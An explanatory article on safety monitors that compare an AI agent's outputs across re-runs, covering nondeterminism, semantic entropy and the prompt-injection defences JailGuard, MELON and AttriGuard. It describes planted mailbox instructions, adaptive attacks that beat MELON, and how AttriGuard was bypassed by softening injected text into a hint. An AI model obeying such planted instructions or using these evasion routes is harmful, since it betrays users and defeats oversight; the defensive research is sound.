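# Reliable decisions from safety monitors when a model's outputs vary from run to run

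## What the monitor does and where the randomness comes from

A runtime safety monitor uses one or more of a model's outputs to decide, while the AI system is in use, whether to let an output pass, escalate it to a person, or block it. Some monitors run the model again on the same input and compare the new output with the first. In most conventional software, any mismatch would be a warning. But a language model writes text piece by piece, choosing among likely continuations, so its second output often differs for reasons unrelated to danger. These monitors therefore have to distinguish ordinary variation from variation associated with harm, and they will sometimes mistake one for the other.

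### One tool call through the monitor

One example is an office assistant that reads a user's mail and can act on it. It is an agent, meaning that software around the language model converts some of the model's text into actions, known as tool calls. When the user asks it to send the quarterly figures to the finance team, the agent proposes a tool call with the finance mailing list as the recipient and the figures as the attachment.

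Before the email is sent, the monitor gives the same input again to the model it checks, called the monitored model, and gets a second proposal. Each output drawn for an input is a sample. The monitor computes a score from the samples. In the simplest version, the score is 1 if the two proposals differ in recipient or attachment and 0 if they agree. The threshold is the score at which the monitor raises an alarm, here 1. If the second proposal also picks the finance list, the score is 0 and the email is sent. If it picks someone else, the score is 1 and the email waits for a person to look at it.

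Disagreement between runs can be a sign of harm. Suppose a message in the mailbox contains a planted instruction to forward the figures to an outside address. The agent might follow it in some runs and ignore it in others, so re-runs would disagree with a harmful call more often than with a harmless one. For illustration, assume that a re-run disagrees with the proposed call 5% of the time when the call is harmless and 40% of the time when it is harmful. This monitor relies on the harmful behaviour being inconsistent, so it would never detect the harm if the agent followed the planted instruction every time.

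On a test with 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful calls, the expected counts are these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls | 50 (false alarms) | 950 | 1,000 |
| Harmful calls | 400 | 600 (misses) | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that raise none, here 60%. The power is one minus the miss rate, or 40%.

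The monitor's verdict on a single call is partly luck, and the table doesn't show how often two checks of the same call, each with a fresh re-run, give different verdicts. This flip rate is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%, for a harmful call and 9.5% for a harmless one. An analyst who repeats the check and sees the alarm disappear therefore learns little.

### How a language model chooses a token

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary, go through one step of the process. The model reads the text so far and computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

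$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole step. The temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for a tool or reply, with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first four columns below are theirs, as percentages. The last column, added here, is the sum of the squared probabilities.

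| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 32% |

So at temperature 1 two honest runs of this agent would choose different actions more often than not, although nothing is wrong with either.

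The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm that supplies a number between 0 and 1. The probabilities divide that interval among the tokens. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.5 selects "look up order" and a draw of 0.7 selects "escalate case". The seed is the number that starts the generator. The same seed, probabilities and order of draws produce the same tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent method that most current serving software uses. It adds random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. The seed fixes the noise, which also lets a second party replay a run.

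A different token may only change the phrasing of an ordinary chat reply, but it can change what an agent does, because each token becomes part of the input for the next and the finished text becomes an action. Once the email agent has written the first letters of a different recipient's name, it generates the rest of the tool call to fit them.

### Four sources of variation

The draw just described is deliberate sampling, which an operator can turn off. A comparison monitor's results can also vary because of numerical differences that depend on server load, randomness in the monitor if it is also a model, and differences between requests.

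All this assumes that the re-run receives the same input. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing a seed does not stop a web page or a database row from changing. If a new message reaches the mailbox between the agent's proposal and the monitor's re-run, the monitor is comparing outputs from two different inputs. The remedy is to store the exact text the model received, along with any tool results, and replay them in the re-run.

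### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

The formula above is undefined at *T* = 0, so serving software treats temperature zero as an instruction to take the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. This involves no random draw, so one might expect it to give the same text every time.

Horace He and colleagues tested that expectation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as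 "New York City".

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 1,230 + 4 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and found 102 different totals.

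A language model performs an enormous number of such sums, and their order can change from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab showed that, for language models, this is mostly not because the parallel units of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable sequence, which is the usual explanation. The model's computation normally contains no step whose result depends on which unit finishes first. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU with the same data gave exactly the same bits each time.

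To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request may land in batches of different sizes on different occasions. The low-level GPU routines, called kernels, split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The server is deterministic, in that exactly the same set of requests would give the same outputs, but the email agent's user has no access to or control over the other requests, and usually the monitor doesn't either. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw from the last step, but the logits going into that step still vary as much as before.

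These differences are tiny, and they matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tested this on a small Qwen model by running each text alone, alone again as a control, and then in a batch of 32. The control never differed from the first run. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading logits were within 0.05 of each other. These rare changes add up over a long answer. When a model wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the solo and batched runs, before any remedy was tried.

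The variation also does not grow smoothly with load. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a prompt whose output under greedy decoding changed from token 58 onward in a batch of 8 but matched the original in batches of 32 and 128. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model was perfectly stable on 512-token texts at every batch size they tried, but on 384-token texts, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the gap between the leading logits at more than half of the steps. Testing only the longer texts would have missed the problem.

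### What batch-invariant kernels change

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels to add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but the kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the faster of two deterministic versions, which the company had put little effort into optimising. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the open-source serving engine SGLang built on the kernels within weeks.

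Finer number formats also reduce the problem. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching changed 320 tokens in the coarse bfloat16 format, 45 in the finer float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic, which needs about twice the memory and computation. They also trained models to widen the gap between their two leading tokens. This reduced the share of differing solutions from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. That seems a poor tradeoff for a safety check, since more than a third of cases would still differ.

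This variation occasionally affects behaviour relevant to safety monitoring. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, looked for prompts that a model refuses in one batch setting and answers in another. Automated scoring flagged 63 candidates, and manual review accepted 17 of them, roughly 0.16% of the full test set. Kadadekar then re-ran 55 cases whose labels had changed before, a mix of safety prompts and ordinary questions. On the standard version of the serving engine vLLM, 22 of them changed again, and with its batch-invariant setting none did. This is good evidence that batching caused the changes, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary traffic would be affected, because the 55 cases were selected for their sensitivity.

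The kernels are worth using for the email monitor if the operator controls the server, but are less helpful otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only while the model, software and device all stay fixed, and many deployments mix several types of GPU. The kernels also don't remove the randomness from deliberate sampling, so an agent's outputs at temperature 1 will still vary unless someone also fixes the seed.

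### Randomness in the monitor, and differences between requests

Ordinary code can compare two recipient addresses and give the same result every time. Comparing the bodies of two emails is harder, so a designer may ask a second language model whether they say the same thing. The monitor's verdicts can then vary from run to run for the same reasons as the monitored model's outputs. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation too, but doesn't eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it cut one judging model's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% and another's from 13.9% to 7.9%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) still saw a rate of about 5% for the main judge in a later set of tests. An operator can isolate the monitor's variation by saving the monitored model's samples and rerunning only the monitor on them to see whether the verdict changes.

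Requests also differ in how much the model's response varies from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which ran harmful prompts repeatedly with different seeds and temperatures, found that models refused most of them consistently but refused borderline prompts on some runs and not others. An average can hide this difference. The 5% in the email example could mean that every harmless call has a 5% chance of disagreement on each re-run, or that nine calls in ten never disagree and the tenth, perhaps because the user has two colleagues called Anna, disagrees half the time. With one re-run, both cases give the same false alarm rate. With two, both re-runs disagree with the proposal in 0.25% of harmless calls in the first case and 2.5% in the second. A designer who assumed the first case and required two disagreements before raising an alarm would get ten times as many false alarms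 as planned if the second case were true, and the same users would keep getting them.

### The consistent comparison problem

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter compares their results so that one team's mistake cannot cause a failure by itself. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that the voter can fail even when the programs are correct, because there is no way to guarantee that programs will reach the same decision when they compare the results of finite-precision calculations.

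*Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of Laura Pullum's textbook on software fault tolerance, retells their example. Three programs compute a quantity from a sensor reading and compare it with a fixed cut-off. Because of rounding, two results fall just below the cut-off and one just above, so the third program takes a different path. The other two then reach a second cut-off and split in the same way. The voter receives three different answers, each acceptable by itself, and has no majority.

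Adding a tolerance does not help. If the programs treat values within some small distance of the cut-off as equal to it, the same problem reappears at the edge of that distance. Rounding fails for a similar reason, as does any other rule that each program applies on its own. If such a rule always gave neighbouring values the same result, then 1 and 2 would share a result, as would 2 and 3, and so on up the scale. Every value would then have the same result, making the comparison useless.

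Greedy decoding makes this type of comparison between the two largest logits for each token. Batch-invariant kernels avoid the impossibility result because they make the logits identical, whereas a tolerance would only require them to be close. The monitor's threshold is also a cut-off, so when its score comes from finite-precision numbers such as token probabilities, two correct computations of the same score can fall on opposite sides of it. Moving the threshold only changes which cases are affected.

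For simple systems, Brilliant and colleagues proposed a confidence signal, in which a program flags its answer as doubtful when its value falls close to a cut-off, and the voter leaves that answer out. The natural counterpart for the email agent is to send scores near the threshold to a person. A case can still cross an edge of that band, but it then moves between a human decision and an automatic one rather than directly from pass to block.

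## Choosing which outputs to compare

The email monitor described so far re-runs the model on the same input and treats a mismatch as a warning. A designer can instead change the input, or part of the agent's context, before the re-run. This choice determines which harms the monitor can detect and whether a match or a mismatch is the warning sign. Harmless variation between runs causes false alarms if the monitor flags mismatches, and misses if it flags matches.

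### Repeating the same input

Monitors that run a model several times on the same input come mostly from research on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. They rely on the assumption, set out in *SAC3* (2023), that a model will give similar answers each time if it has learned the relevant fact and will invent contradictory ones if it hasn't. These monitors therefore treat low self-consistency, meaning little agreement between a model's own samples, as a warning sign.

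SelfCheckGPT is a simple method that draws several more responses to the same input and checks whether they support or contradict the model's main response. It needs only the text of the responses, so it works without access to the model's internals. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, tested two variants. One compares responses using BERTScore, a measure of textual similarity. The other uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another.

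Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread across different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure in three steps. The monitor draws *n* samples, groups those that have the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. Two samples have the same meaning if each implies the other. If group *i* contains *nᵢ* of the samples and there are *k* groups, the entropy is

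$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\ln\frac{n_i}{n}$$

Suppose the monitor draws ten proposals from the email agent. Six address the finance mailing list, two the finance director, one the accounts office and one an outside auditor. The shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 contribute 0.31, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.23 to the sum, so the entropy is 1.09. It would be 0 if all ten proposals agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

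### Why ten samples understate the entropy

A recipient that the agent chooses in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. The formula then gives that recipient no weight and gives the others too much, which can make the entropy estimate much too low. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the true entropy is 0.69. With only two samples, the estimate is 0 when they match and 0.69 when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.35, half the true value.

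McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If several meanings have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. The Good-Turing estimate of coverage is 1 − *f₁*/*n*, where *f₁* is the number of meanings seen once. In the email example two recipients appear once, so the estimated coverage is 0.8, and the estimated number of recipients is 4/0.8, or 5. The Chao-Shen formula then adjusts the entropy:

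$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \ln(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

Here *p̂ᵢ* is the observed share of meaning *i* and *Ĉ* is the coverage. The formula shrinks each share to account for unseen meanings, then divides each term by the chance that a meaning with the reduced share would appear at least once in *n* samples. This raises the email agent's entropy from 1.09 to 1.42. McCabe and colleagues tested a refined version on five models and four sets of questions, using an entropy estimate from 100 samples as the reference. With ten samples, the refined version had a smaller average squared error than the uncorrected formula for all 20 combinations of model and question set.

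Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the undercount in *Mind the Unseen Mass*. Compared with a reference of 100 samples, the number of meanings observed was off by an average of 4.18 with 5 samples, 3.65 with 10 and 1.54 with 50. But a more accurate count does not always make a better detector. Their estimator improved detection of wrong answers at 5 samples, while at 10 the uncorrected entropy did slightly better. A detector only has to rank wrong answers above right ones, so an error that lowers all the scores by a similar amount does little harm. The error matters if the operator changes the number of samples, because a threshold chosen for 10 would be too high for 5.

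Researchers usually measure this ranking by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong response a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On tool calls, with five samples per input, Li and colleagues found that the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.67 and 0.79 on four models. Semantic entropy scored 0.60 and 0.63 on the two Llama models. SAPLMA, a classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, scored between 0.86 and 0.93, but it needs labelled training data and access to those activations. The wrong calls in this test were the models' own mistakes, so the figures are weak evidence of how well any of these methods would detect an attack.

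### Altering the input

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early detector that changes the input before each run. It looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and for prompts that hijack the model for another task. Many of these attacks depend on a precise template or string of characters, so small edits often break them. Ordinary requests usually produce much the same answer after the same edits, so disagreement between outputs again suggests an attack.

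JailGuard first makes several variants of the prompt, for example by inserting characters, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into another language and back. It gives each variant to the model and converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then computes the cosine similarity *Sᵢⱼ* between every two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Dividing each row of similarities by its total gives a profile *Qᵢ* of how response *i* relates to all the others. JailGuard compares the profiles using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

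$$Q_i(k)=\frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_j S_{ij}},\qquad D_{ij}=\sum_k Q_i(k)\ln\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

The monitor raises an alarm if any *Dᵢⱼ* reaches the threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.02 for text prompts to GPT-3.5. Suppose seven of eight responses are identical and the eighth has a similarity of 0.8 to the rest. The largest divergence is about 0.01, so there is no alarm. If the similarity is 0.7 instead, the largest divergence is about 0.03, so a single unusual answer can trigger an alarm.

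If the edits break an attack in every variant, the model refuses them all and the responses agree, so comparing them would not reveal the attack. JailGuard therefore treats an input as an attack whenever the model refuses every variant, regardless of how much the responses differ. This rule would also flag a harmless request that the model always refuses.

On a collection of 11,000 items with 15 types of attack, JailGuard classified 86.14% of text inputs and 82.90% of image inputs correctly. Its accuracy on harmless inputs was somewhat above 80%, which would mean a false alarm on nearly one request in five. The tests used GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, which are now old. A related defence, SmoothLLM, perturbs the prompt and combines the responses by voting. Neither approach suits the email agent very well, since a planted instruction in plain English would probably still work after a few misspellings.

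### MELON: removing the user's task

Security researchers call the attack on the email agent indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's instructions reach the model through content it reads while working. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MELON* that when such an attack succeeds, the agent's next action depends mainly on the planted text and very little on the user's request. Their monitor therefore runs the agent again without the request and treats a matching action as a sign of an attack.

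At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Combine everything the agent's tools have returned so far into one text.
2. Give the model this text with a neutral task in place of the user's, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it.
3. Store any tool calls from this masked run, along with those from earlier steps.
4. Run the agent normally on the user's real task to get its proposed calls.
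5. Raise an alarm if the embedding of any proposed call has a cosine similarity above 0.8 to that of any stored call.

If the mailbox contains a planted instruction to forward the figures, the masked run should forward them too, and the two calls match. If the mailbox is harmless, the masked run should produce only a summary, with no call to match.

The store of earlier calls matters because the two runs can reach the planted instruction at different times. The masked run has no other work to do, while the normal run may finish the user's task first. In a test on GPT-4o, removing the store raised the share of successful attacks from 0.95% to 1.75%. Comparing the agent's whole output instead of only its tool calls raised it to 17.33%. Ordinary variation in the accompanying text caused the monitor to miss attacks even when the calls were identical.

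Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. On GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks, or 9.28%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to act on instructions in outside content, for example to pay a bill using the account number written on it. They argue that these cases are real security risks. But many users would expect an assistant to be able to pay a bill, and the alarm would probably recur each time they asked.

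In 73% of 66 attacks that MELON missed, the agent achieved the attacker's aim through its written reply, for instance by recommending an expensive purchase. MELON checks only tool calls, so it missed these. In another 15%, the agent used information it already had in the normal run but fetched it again in the masked run, so the tool calls did not match.

### AttriGuard: weakening outside content

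He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, do the reverse. They keep the user's task and weaken the influence of the outside content. A call that the user's request supports should still appear in the re-run, while a call that a planted instruction caused should disappear. Disagreement therefore signals danger. The steps are these:

1. The agent proposes tool calls from the user's task and the full history.
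2. A second language model rewrites newly arrived outside content so that it reads less like an instruction. At the standard setting, it turns code-like structures into prose and commands into third-person statements. A stronger setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for an action.
3. The agent receives the same task and the same record of its past actions, with the rewritten content in place of the original, and proposes its next calls again.
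4. Each original call goes ahead if an equivalent call appears in the re-run. Otherwise the monitor blocks it and returns an empty result with a warning.

Keeping the past actions fixed prevents false alarms unrelated to the content. If the agent started over, it might take a different but equally good route, and the two sets of calls would no longer match. The agent continues to act on the original content because rewriting can remove details it needs. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, acting only on rewritten content reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 70.6% to 61.8%.

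The table gives each team's own AgentDojo results. The attack figures are averages over four fixed attack templates.

| Defence and model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, with defence | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| MELON, o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
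| MELON, Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 0% | 57.6% | 67.4% |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0% | 59.8% | 54.3% |

The improvement on harmless tasks with Gemini is nine tasks out of 92, and run-to-run variation may explain part of it. The two teams' figures are not directly comparable, because they used different attack templates and He and colleagues left out 62 of 944 attack cases. In those cases, the attack worked through text alone or the user had left the decision to the outside content. MELON's tests included both situations, which account for most of its misses and all of its false alarms on GPT-4o. However, when He and colleagues tested MELON on their own cases with Llama 3.3, 10.5% of attacks succeeded, far more than Zhu and colleagues had found.

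Fixed templates are also a weak test, because a real attacker can adapt to the defence. In tests by He and colleagues, an automated attacker received a description of each defence and up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. Against AttriGuard at its stronger setting, it succeeded in 4 cases on Gemini 2.5 (6.6%) and 6 on Llama 3.3 (9.8%). Against MELON on Gemini, it succeeded in 50 (82%), although the fixed templates had never beaten MELON on the same cases. With only 61 cases, the 6.6% figure is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 16%, but the difference between the two defences is far too large to be chance. Allowing 500 attempts produced no more successes against AttriGuard on Gemini.

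In every successful attack on AttriGuard, the attacker got the agent to visit a particular website by softening the planted text into a hint that more information was available there. Visiting the site was then a plausible step in the user's own task, so the call also appeared in the re-run. For the email agent, an equivalent attack might present an outside address as the finance team's new one.

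On Llama, AttriGuard roughly doubled the agent's input tokens per task, from about 22,800 to 45,400, and increased the time per task from 14 seconds to 41. The token counts exclude those used by the model that rewrites the content. On Gemini, the agent's token use barely rose, but only because the undefended agent had used so many tokens carrying out the attackers' instructions. MELON requires about twice as many model calls as an undefended agent.

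### Deciding whether two outputs are the same

All of these designs need a rule for when two outputs count as the same. Both teams set the temperature to zero, but He and colleagues still saw some variation between runs. At higher temperatures, reusing the same seed would help only partly in MELON or AttriGuard, because the changed context alters the probabilities the model samples from.

Exact matching is the simplest rule and works well for a recipient or an amount of money. Ordinary code can first remove differences in formatting or argument order. But exact matching fails when a tool call contains free text, because two runs will rarely produce the same email, even without an attack. He et al. tried it in AttriGuard on GPT-4.1-mini. It still blocked every attack, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.6% to 64.7%. In MELON, exact matching would miss some attacks. Zhu et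 al. give the example of two calls that send data to the same attacker under different subject lines.

One remedy is to compare only the arguments that matter for security. MELON compares only the recipients of an email, and the recipient and amount of a payment. This is sensible when a match raises the alarm, because ignoring the subject and body makes an attack easier to recognise. It would be dangerous in the email monitor from the previous section, which looks for mismatches. That monitor would miss an injected instruction that kept the finance list as the recipient but changed the attachment.

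Embedding similarity tolerates differences in wording, but it can also hide differences that matter. Zhu and colleagues warn that with a low threshold, a payment to an attacker can match a payment to a friend. In their tests on GPT-4o, the threshold made little difference, and attack success stayed between 0.95% and 1.11% for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. The choice of comparison rule can matter much more for questions with written answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten samples for each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions when grouped by overlapping pairs of words, and for 79% when grouped by embeddings. A monitor that flags disagreement would therefore flag 60% of the questions under the word-pair rule and 21% under the embedding rule, with no change in the model.

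A judge model can take the purpose of a call into account. AttriGuard first checks whether the re-run contains a call to the same tool. The original call fails if there is none, and passes if there is one with identical arguments. The judge is used only when the tool matches but the arguments differ. It sees the user's task and the competing calls, and decides whether the original call still fits the task. Ordinary code therefore does most of the work, which limits how often the judge's randomness can affect a verdict. An attacker may also try to influence the judge. Some of the optimised attacks on AttriGuard contained text aimed at the rewriting and judging stages, although none of the successful ones worked that way.

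Judges and NLI models can also be inconsistent across a group of samples. A judge might accept that A means the same as B and that B means the same as C, but deny that A means the same as C. Semantic entropy assigns samples to groups one at a time, so the number of groups could depend on the order of the samples. Tolerances caused the same problem in N-version programming.

None of these rules helps if the monitor compares the wrong calls. Suppose a user asks the email agent to send the figures and add a reminder to the calendar. The agent may propose both calls together in the original run but only the email in the re-run, leaving the reminder for the next step. A monitor that compares one step at a time finds no match for the reminder and blocks it. He and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the agent, in both runs, to make all independent calls in the same step. Removing that instruction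 lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 70.6% to 67.6%. MELON stores earlier calls, so it can also match calls made at different steps, but only when the masked run makes the call first.

These small mismatches make a false alarm more likely over a long task. If each harmless call has an independent 5% chance of failing the comparison, as in the illustrative email example, a task with 18 calls has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. Some of AgentDojo's travel tasks need up to 18 calls, and with AttriGuard on Llama 3.3 the share of harmless travel tasks completed fell by about 20%. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's unstable behaviour over long sequences, and suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call rather than blocking it.

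### When the model makes the same mistake every time

Any design that repeats the same input misses a mistake that the model makes in every run, as the simple email monitor does. *SAC3* raised this problem for hallucinations in 2023. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured it on trivia and science questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They classed a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing. On four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

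The low figures partly result from how these errors are defined. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed, so their entropy is zero or close to it. Correct answers sometimes vary, which gives them higher entropy than the errors and pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The trend with model size is more informative. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, repeated sampling will be unable to detect a growing share of the remaining errors.

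Training a raw language model to be an assistant can also reduce the variation these monitors depend on. Liu compared two versions of Qwen3-14B and found that all ten samples fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the raw model and 28.5% with the assistant. The effect was much smaller in some other models, at 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. Changing the sampling did not solve the problem, as 38% of all TruthfulQA questions still gave a single group at temperature 1.5. An operator could therefore measure how often the monitored model's samples all agree before adopting a monitor that relies on disagreement.

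Mistakes can also become more consistent within a single response. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first in a series of false claims with the false claims that immediately followed it. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. Once the model has written a false statement, it continues as though that statement were true. An agent might do the same after an early mistake, and re-runs that start from the recorded history could then repeat the consequences of the mistake without any disagreement between them.

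This evidence concerns factual errors, but the same logic applies to harmful actions. In the email example, the 40% disagreement rate for harmful calls and the 5% rate for harmless ones are both averages. Every harmful call could have a 40% chance of disagreement on each re-run, or half could never disagree while the other half disagree 80% of the time. With five re-runs and an alarm on any disagreement, the monitor catches 92% of harmful calls in the first case and 50% in the second. Drawing more samples or changing the rule for when to stop cannot raise the second figure above 50%.

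Changing the context avoids part of this problem. An agent that follows a planted instruction every time is easy for MELON to detect, because the masked run will follow it too. But both MELON and AttriGuard detect only actions caused by outside content. Suppose the model itself has a harmful tendency to copy in an outside address whenever it sends financial figures. AttriGuard's re-run would contain the same call, so the call would pass. MELON's masked run would not include the request to send figures, so it would contain no matching call.

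Another option is to use a second model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They then trained classifiers on the internal activations of both the original model and a second model reading the same answer. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93, compared with between 0.75 and 0.86 using the original model alone. The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models, and models with similar training data may share more mistakes. Two different models would also probably disagree about harmless calls more often than one model does with itself, so an operator would have to measure separately how often they ordinarily disagree.

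## Measuring how much honest runs differ

The 5% and 40% disagreement rates in the email example are assumptions. To choose a real threshold, an operator first needs to run the same cases through the model and the monitor several times and count how often the result changes. This repeat-run study shows how much results ordinarily vary, whether the variation comes from the model or the monitor, and whether it affects all requests or only a few.

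### What to run and what to hold fixed

The cases should come from the traffic the monitor will see. Harmful cases are rare there, so the operator has to add some and report them separately. The operator may also need to oversample ambiguous cases. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested language models that read a record of an agent's actions and label it safe or unsafe under a written policy. In one of their two main benchmarks, about 10% of records were ambiguous, meaning that strict and lenient human labels differed, so they drew 150 clear and 150 ambiguous records. A study that oversamples ambiguous cases has to reweight its averages to match the traffic. If verdicts flipped 2% of the time on clear cases and 12% on ambiguous ones (illustrative figures), the even split would give a flip rate of 7%, but the rate in traffic with 10% ambiguous cases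 would be 3%.

The study should hold fixed the model version, the temperature, the instructions and the stored input, including any tool results. The operator should spread the runs over different times of day so that server load varies as it will in use. The operator should also turn off caching, because a provider that returns a saved answer hides the variation. Ayyagari did not turn off caching, and describes the resulting flip rates as lower bounds.

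A study should count unreadable verdicts separately. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of a judge's verdicts were missing because its response reached the length limit before it gave a verdict. Requiring a structured output format removed almost all of these failures. A live monitor has to pass, block or escalate even when it gets no verdict, so leaving these cases out of the study would make the monitor look more reliable than it is.

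With agents, the operator must also decide whether to repeat a whole task or a single step. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) repeated desktop tasks three times from a clean reset. Even the first screenshots differed because of clocks, notifications and web content. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks failed completely in one run and earned some credit in another. *WatchPoint* (2026) found that 113 of 980 web development tasks (11.5%) passed in one of two runs at temperature zero and failed in the other. In a whole task, an early difference can alter every later step. The email monitor re-runs one proposal from a stored input, so its study should repeat that single step too.

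### Flip rate and conditional flip rate

Suppose the study runs case *i* a total of *R* times and the monitor raises an alarm in *a* of them. The flip rate for that case is the share of pairs of runs with different verdicts:

$$f_i = \frac{a(R-a)}{R(R-1)/2}$$

If three of a case's ten runs raise an alarm, 21 of the 45 pairs of runs have different verdicts, so the case's flip rate is 47%. The overall flip rate is the average over all cases. Ayyagari expresses it as the product of the waver fraction, which is the share of cases whose verdict changes at least once, and the conditional flip rate, which is the average flip rate among those cases.

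These measures can show whether the 5% disagreement in the email example comes evenly from all harmless calls or mostly from a few. The table shows what a study with ten re-runs of each call would find on average.

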